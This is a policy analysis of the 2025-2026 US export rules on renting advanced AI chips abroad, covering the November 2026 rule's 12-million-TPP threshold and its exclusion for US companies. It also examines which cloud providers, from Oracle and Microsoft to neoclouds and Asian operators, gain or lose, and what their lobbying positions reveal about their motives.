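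*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Cloud verification meets these conditions, since only the providers know how many foreign customers and resellers they have. But an industry can use its better information to defeat a rule as easily as to shape one.

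Public comments are one way to give regulators such information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations related to AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone, but they could not observe private meetings. Citations are also a poor measure of persuasion, because an official may learn more from one provider's account of its sign-up process than from 20 academic references.

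Their review of earlier work shows that influence is hard to prove. Some studies found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to protect themselves in court. So when the government does what a company requested, that is weak evidence that the request was the cause.

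### Other reasons to support a rule

**Protection from liability.** If an attacker uses a provider's machines, the provider may face lawsuits and bad publicity. If the law specifies which checks the provider must make, it can answer that it made them. A company with this motive would ask for precise instructions and safe harbors, and would favor arrangements that make someone else responsible for the hardest judgments. BSA's request that customers file their own reports on AI training fits this motive, though it also fits a wish to save money.

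**Heading off stricter rules.** A company may support a mild rule because it fears a severe one. When some members of Congress proposed to ban chip rentals to China, a provider that wanted to keep its Chinese customers had reason to offer identity checks instead. Companies can also act before any law exists. Several experts in the RAND study thought AI developers' voluntary safety commitments were setting the agenda for later regulation. If this motive is strong, support for checks should rise and fall with the likelihood of a ban.

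The US government is a major cloud customer, so a provider that wants its business has reason to appear helpful on national security. The company might support the government's aims in general terms while opposing expensive details, since the general support earns most of the goodwill. It would also want the rule to recognize the security certifications it already holds for government work.

**Selling compliance services.** Some companies earn money by helping others comply with rules. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled after the GDPR took effect, even as their use of every other kind of vendor fell. A hyperscaler could sell identity checks to its resellers, as Kelly and Saade proposed. The income would be tiny compared with its revenue from renting machines, so this is a more plausible motive for specialist verification companies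 to support the rules than for Amazon or Microsoft.

### What each explanation predicts

A general endorsement of KYC fits nearly all of these motives, and a company gives up nothing by making one. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. A company's position on the details of a rule reveals more about its motives, because different motives lead to different requests.

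| Explanation | Scope | Thresholds | Exemptions | Duties on the firm itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the public | Wherever the danger is greatest | Set by risk, even if they catch the firm's best customers | Only for providers that show they control abuse | Accepts costly duties, including on its own AI models |
| Existing compliance systems | Customers it already checks | High enough to leave out most online accounts | For current programs and certificates | Accepts current practice, resists new work |
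| Advantage over smaller rivals | Broad, including small hosts and cheap accounts | Low or absent | None for small firms | Accepts costs that it can recover through prices or sales |
| Protection from liability | Clearly defined | A fixed number | Safe harbors | Prefers a checklist and shared responsibility |
| Heading off stricter rules | Narrower than the rule it fears | High | Generous | Offers voluntary commitments |
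| Government contracts | Matches officials' security priorities | Little preference | For government security certificates | Accepts visible duties |
| Selling compliance services | Broad | Low | Few | Wants permission to run checks for others |

A large provider's position on checking ordinary customers who sign up online would show most clearly whether it wants to burden small hosts or avoid new work. It would favor checks on all these customers if it wanted to burden small hosts, but resist them if it wanted to avoid work, since it doesn't verify most of these customers either. A high threshold would exempt both the small hosts and most of the large provider's own accounts, so it would do little to burden web hosts, although requiring a license for providers above the threshold could still hurt neoclouds.

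Some positions reveal much less about a firm's motives. A firm might support automatic exemptions for certified providers to avoid duplicate work, or because it knows its smaller rivals lack certificates. It might oppose an exemption for small hosts to burden them, or because it fears attackers would move there. Its other proposals can help distinguish these motives. A firm worried only about attackers could support shared verification services or free tools for small hosts, which would improve security and reduce those hosts' disadvantage, while a firm seeking an advantage would have little reason to support such measures.

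A firm's concern for the public is hardest to distinguish from its other motives when the rule costs it nothing. The best evidence of that concern would be support for a duty that brings the firm no commercial benefit. For example, a provider could support having to report its own large training runs on the same terms as its customers', or pay for identity checks in countries where no law requires them.

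## Who gains from the 2025 and 2026 export rules on rented chips?

American cloud companies gain more from these rules than foreign ones, and where a company is headquartered matters more than its size. The November 2026 rule lets US-headquartered companies send advanced chips to Southeast Asia without a license that their Asian competitors now need. The rule also makes it hard for any provider to keep large Chinese customers in data centers abroad. Among the largest American providers, this restriction probably matters most to Oracle.

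### From selling chips to renting them

For years, US export law let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad that it barred them from buying. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and repeated this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

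Since November 2023, BIS has required suppliers to get a license to export advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is in China, even if the company receives them in Malaysia. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The November 2026 rule extends the same test to companies that rent chips instead of buying them.

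By then the rentals had become large. Introl, a company that installs data center equipment, describes two in its post *Remote Access Security Act*. INF Tech, a Chinese company, rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, secured 15,000 through the Japanese provider Datasection in contracts worth $1.2 billion. Malaysian data centers had also become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation discussed in Parekh's *AI* (2026). Parekh argues that the US government had mostly chosen this system itself, for good reasons.

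### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration used BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, to try to control where advanced chips went. The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies had easy access to chips, arms-embargoed countries such as China had almost none, and everyone else faced limits on quantity.

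A trusted American cloud company could apply for a single approval that covered its data centers in most countries, instead of seeking a license for each large shipment. In return, it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in top-tier countries, including the United States. It could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

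The 7 percent limit favored the largest companies. A provider with a million AI chips could have placed 70,000 of them in Malaysia, but one with 100,000 could have placed only 7,000. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, concluded that the rule arguably made foreign expansion easier for Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

Oracle objected strongly to the rule. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, argued in January 2025 that it would shrink the market for American cloud and chip companies and push other countries toward Chinese technology. Oracle had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia three months earlier, so a limit on chips there directly threatened its plans.

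Microsoft was calmer at first. Smith said in January that the company was confident it could meet the rule's security standards. By late February he was asking the Trump administration to drop the quantity limits but keep the security standards, because he expected middle-tier countries to turn to China if they could not rely on American supplies.

Microsoft's request is mixed evidence that it wanted to hold back competitors. The limits would have hurt Oracle more than Microsoft, so Microsoft would have defended them if it mainly wanted an advantage over Oracle. But Microsoft also wanted to sell more cloud services in middle-tier countries, and the security standards it wanted to keep would have been easiest for companies like Microsoft to meet.

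The Biden administration clearly meant to help American technology companies as a group. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The extra advantage for the largest American companies looks more like a side effect of setting limits as percentages than a goal.

Hardly anyone had time to benefit from the rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

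### Two bills that affect cloud companies differently

The GAIN AI Act would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that officials in Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Nvidia opposed it. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final version in December 2025.

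Microsoft and Amazon had an obvious reason to support the bill. They buy many of Nvidia's chips, and in 2025 they couldn't get enough computing power to meet demand. The bill would have moved them ahead of Chinese buyers at Nvidia's expense. It would have given the same priority to CoreWeave, a smaller American cloud provider, so Microsoft and Amazon's support is not evidence that they wanted to hurt smaller American clouds.

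The GAIN AI Act also did not restrict chip rentals. A Chinese company that can't buy chips is more likely to rent them, so a limit on sales could bring foreign data centers more Chinese customers. A cloud company could therefore support the bill on national security grounds without giving up any business.

The Remote Access Security Act would be a better test of that concern for security, because cloud companies could lose customers under it. It would treat some forms of remote access to controlled chips as exports, so the government could require a license for them. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the Senate has not passed it. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) described it as pending in mid-November, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among possible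 future laws.

It is unclear where the largest providers stand on this bill or which of them lobbied on it. Support for the GAIN AI Act does not indicate their position on this bill, because the two bills affect their sales in opposite ways.

### Customer checks by Chinese buyers

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased one restriction on China and attached customer checks to the change. Officials now consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

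To get a license, the exporter must show that enough chips remain for American customers, which resembles the main idea of the GAIN AI Act. A US laboratory must also test the chips before export, and the volume sold to China can't exceed half the volume sold in the United States.

The Chinese company that receives the chips must also use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s, for example, has to screen the customers who rent them. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users who are located in China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent is in one of them.

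These checks are hard to enforce on a company outside American control. A Chinese cloud provider has little commercial reason to refuse a paying customer that the US government distrusts, and US officials can't easily inspect the provider's records. The government's main sanction is to refuse the next license, which should work best on a buyer that expects to need more American chips.

Under this rule, Nvidia gains sales and Chinese cloud companies get more chips. Companies that rent chips outside China to Chinese customers may lose some business, because customers who can buy H200s at home have less need to rent abroad. The condition on American supply gives US hyperscalers some protection.

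### How the November 2026 rule works

The November 2026 rule puts the license duty on whoever supplies or transfers the chips. A supplier has to work through roughly four questions:

1. **Are the chips covered?** The rule applies to advanced AI chips and servers that contain them. A foreign manufacturer can't avoid it by building a few controlled American chips into its own machine.
2. **Is there an export or transfer?** Shipping a chip from the United States to Japan counts, and so does sending it on from Japan to Thailand. A change of use within a foreign country can also count, for example when an operator that served only Japanese companies takes on a large Chinese customer.
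3. **Who will use the data center?** The supplier has to consider companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
4. **How much computing power will they get?** If the supplier knows that these customers will together get more than 12 million units of total processing performance, it needs a license.

Total processing performance (TPP) has been the standard measure in US chip rules since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

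TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An Nvidia H100 can perform up to about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,832. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP varies with the bit length, the highest value counts. Nvidia's published speeds give the following approximate TPPs.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
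|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000 | 200 to 223 |

Three of Nvidia's largest B300 racks, with 72 chips each, are enough to exceed the threshold. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were B200s, they would come to about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. The 4,000 A100s that the Chinese university institute sought in 2024 would come to about 20 million.

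This threshold is far below the ones proposed to catch frontier AI training. 758 H100s would complete less than 2 percent of a training run of 10^26 operations in the 60 days that Heim and Egan allowed for it. But the threshold leaves out individuals and most small companies, because renting that many chips would cost about $2.7 million a month at Heim and Egan's price of $5 per chip-hour.

### Why providers have to trace ownership

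To know whether a customer counts toward the limit, a provider has to identify the customer's ultimate parent and where that parent has its headquarters. The 2024 proposed rule would have required providers to identify individual owners instead. If a Chinese investor owned 30 percent of a German startup, the provider would have had to check the investor under the 2024 proposal. Under the November rule, the startup would probably not count as Chinese, because its ultimate parent is not Chinese.

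The rule also covers Chinese companies that get computing power indirectly through a third party, according to Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. For example, a data center in Thailand that rents 400 B200s to a Thai reseller needs to know who the reseller's customers are.

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS also applies the limit to the combined total of "linked data centers", which share work and copy data as if they were one facility. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate.

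This way of counting could be awkward for hyperscalers, whose data centers are closely connected. Suppose a hyperscaler has 100 Chinese customers in Asia and each rents eight H100s. No single customer is near the threshold, but together they use 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP. If BIS counts their use together, as the rule's reference to "aggregate" performance suggests, the hyperscaler has to find out who owns even small customers. A small operator with one building could take the same kind of customer and stay well below the threshold.

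A hyperscaler's chip suppliers also have to ask who will use the chips and for what, because a supplier is liable if it has "knowledge" of a prohibited use. In practice, Nvidia or a server maker needs to know its customers' customers, which banks rarely have to do.

### Deadlines, exemptions and American data centers

Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". For a hyperscaler that buys chips every month, losing access to new ones would be far worse than losing its Chinese customers, but an operator that rents mostly to Chinese companies has a much harder choice.

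BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, but the rule already applies. Shipments on their way when it took effect have until December 21 to arrive, under certain conditions.

The rule also exempts, under certain conditions, recommendation systems for online shops and social media. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, needs a lot of computing power to choose the videos people see. A provider might be able to keep running that work while giving up ByteDance's AI training, but only if it can tell the two apart.

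Data centers inside the United States seem to fall outside the rule. The license requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't apply to a chip sold in Texas for use in Texas. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. American providers could also try to move Chinese customers to domestic sites, though many would hesitate to do so in the current political climate. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap, so the bill matters more to US cloud companies than one would expect from the November rule alone.

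### The separate license for five countries

The November rule also restricts chip shipments by destination, regardless of who uses the chips. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

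Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can qualify for an exclusion from the license requirement, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. If Microsoft wants 10,000 B300s for its own data center in Malaysia, its supplier can send them without a license and report the shipment. A Malaysian company that wants the same chips for a data center next door needs a license, even if all its customers are Malaysian.

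CoreWeave and Lambda can also use the exclusion because they are American, but the Dutch company Nebius apparently can't. The exclusion therefore favors a small American neocloud over a much larger European or Asian company.

The exclusion does not let American companies serve more Chinese customers. If Microsoft rented 1,000 of its Malaysian B300s to a Chinese company, supplying chips to that data center would still require a license under the 12 million limit. The same limit applies in Japan, which is not one of the five countries, so Datasection's business with Tencent would need a license if it continued at the reported size.

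AWS's 2024 warning about losing customers to foreign cloud companies applies much less to these rules, because a Japanese or Malaysian operator with American chips faces the same limit on Chinese customers. Those customers' remaining alternatives are mostly Chinese clouds and Chinese chips, along with smuggled chips.

### What the largest providers sell to Chinese customers

No large American provider publishes what it earns from renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. The available evidence suggests that Oracle depends on this business more than the others do.

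**Oracle.** *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, June 2025) named ByteDance and OpenAI among the drivers of Oracle's cloud growth. ByteDance used very large clusters outside China, according to a discussion of the Diffusion Rule in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Losing ByteDance as an AI customer would hurt Oracle, but Oracle also has enormous orders from OpenAI and could probably find other uses for many of the chips. TikTok's American business is a separate matter, because it has belonged to a US joint venture partly owned by Oracle since January 2026.

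Oracle's opposition to the Diffusion Rule closely matched its interests. The rule restricted chips in Malaysia, where Oracle expected to grow, and Oracle had an important Chinese customer. Glueck's warning about Chinese technology may have been sincere, but it would have helped Oracle's case either way.

**Microsoft.** Smith told Congress in 2024 that China accounted for about 1.5 percent of Microsoft's revenue. That figure covers sales in China, so it may miss Chinese companies that use Azure elsewhere. The Information reported the same year that TikTok was paying Microsoft nearly $20 million a month for access to OpenAI's models. That is nearly $240 million a year, which is a small amount for Microsoft. Microsoft can therefore support limits on China at less cost than Oracle can.

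Many Chinese online sellers and game companies use AWS to reach customers abroad. Most of that work runs on ordinary servers, which the November rule does not cover. Supporting the GAIN AI Act serves Amazon's need for chips without putting this business at risk.

Google's position on these measures is less clear. Google Cloud has no data centers in mainland China and probably has less to lose there than Amazon. Google also trains AI on chips it designs itself, so priority access to Nvidia's chips would have been worth less to it than to Microsoft.

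### What has happened since the rule took effect

Commercial restrictions became stricter than the law. Nvidia had already told foreign cloud companies in early November that more than half of their business had to come from outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the complaint "It will definitely hurt business". After the rule appeared, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

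Some sellers of Nvidia's chips then told neoclouds that they would not supply any chips if the neocloud rented any of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report with two unnamed sources, relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The legal limit is 12 million TPP, so these sellers are forbidding rentals that the rule allows. It is easier for a seller to ban all Chinese customers than to check whether a neocloud has counted them correctly.

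Such private bans probably hurt neoclouds more than hyperscalers. The CNBC report concerns neoclouds, and a chip seller wouldn't lightly refuse a customer as important as Microsoft or Amazon. A neocloud that waits months for chips can't argue about an extra condition. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia also plans to check the location of chips at neoclouds outside the United States, but it has given no start date, and the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

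Asian operators have suffered most so far. Nanos and colleagues collect reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro could not deliver servers customers had already ordered. Operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That equals about 7.5 percent of the world's cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but such contracts usually run for several years, so the effect on any one year is smaller. Some of the delayed business may return if operators get licenses. Even a delay could put a Malaysian company out of business if it borrowed money to build for one Chinese tenant.

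Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects demand for AI computing to weaken at existing and new data centers in Southeast Asia. Malaysia is considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of advanced chips. Singapore's government is studying the rule (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). It said it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

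American companies may gain some of what these operators lose. Asian data centers are looking for US customers, and the price of renting a B300 has fallen by about 7 percent in a month. Thousands of B300s have also come up for resale. A hyperscaler short of computing power, such as Microsoft, could rent chips that an operator had meant for a Chinese company. It could also rent a building and power in Malaysia and install its own chips under the exclusion for American companies.

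The price fall also shows why a burden on rivals doesn't automatically help hyperscalers: the rule has removed Chinese demand as well as restricting Asian supply. A month is too short to judge the lasting effect, and other causes may have contributed. Prices in the region could rise later if few Asian operators get licenses while demand from the rest of the world keeps growing.

| Provider | Likely gain | Likely loss | Net effect so far |
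|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Microsoft and Google | Easier access to five countries, cheaper capacity to rent | Large Chinese AI customers abroad, cost of tracing owners | Probably a small gain |
| Oracle | The same access, including in Malaysia | More exposed through ByteDance | Unclear, possibly a loss |
| US neoclouds | The same access for those that expand abroad | Lower rental prices, sellers' bans on Chinese customers | Mixed |
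| Asian operators with Chinese tenants | Few | Tenants, chip deliveries and loans | A large loss |
| Asian operators with other tenants | Less competition for local customers if rivals fail | Delays and uncertainty over licenses | Probably a loss |

The export rules have little direct effect on US neoclouds that operate only at home. But these neoclouds compete for customers who can choose where to train a model, so cheap chip rental in Malaysia could still lower rental prices in Ohio. Prices would change more slowly for companies with long contracts than for those that rent by the hour.

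### Did the government mean to favor American companies?

The government deliberately gave US-headquartered companies an advantage in the five countries, since it wrote the exclusion into the rule. Its purpose is harder to establish, because the Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that the aim was to prevent evasion, but also that the United States wanted to promote American technology worldwide.

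A reasonable security argument for the exclusion is that US courts can reach an American company's executives, property and bank accounts, so the threat of punishment should work better on it than on a foreign company with few American ties. But the location of a company's headquarters is an imperfect guide to how well it knows its customers. Chinese universities accessed AWS and Azure through intermediaries in 2024, and a careful Singaporean operator might check its customers more thoroughly than a careless American one.

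The rule's origins do not suggest that hyperscalers campaigned for it. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, which is unusual for an export rule. Chinese companies had been hurrying to reserve foreign capacity because they expected tighter controls, according to a Reuters report described in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

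The government could have acted for this political reason and still have listened to American cloud companies about the details. The public record contains no evidence that these companies asked for the exclusion. If they did, the request would have been a poor way to hold back smaller American rivals such as CoreWeave and Lambda, which also receive the exclusion.

The advantages that depend on size look like side effects. Chip sellers impose blanket bans because they fear liability, and a hyperscaler can drop its Chinese customers without risking its business. Large companies also have lawyers who can apply for licenses and argue about what "linked" means. BIS could reduce these effects by publishing clear steps for checking ownership and assuring sellers that they can supply a neocloud that follows those steps.

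The comments due by January 19 should reveal more about the large providers' motives. A provider that wants to keep Chinese customers will probably ask for a higher threshold or for BIS to count each data center separately. One that mainly values its advantage over Asian operators will defend the exclusion for American companies. One that mainly worries about Chinese access to advanced AI would have to support closing the gap for data centers inside the United States, even though leaving it open could let the provider keep that business for itself.
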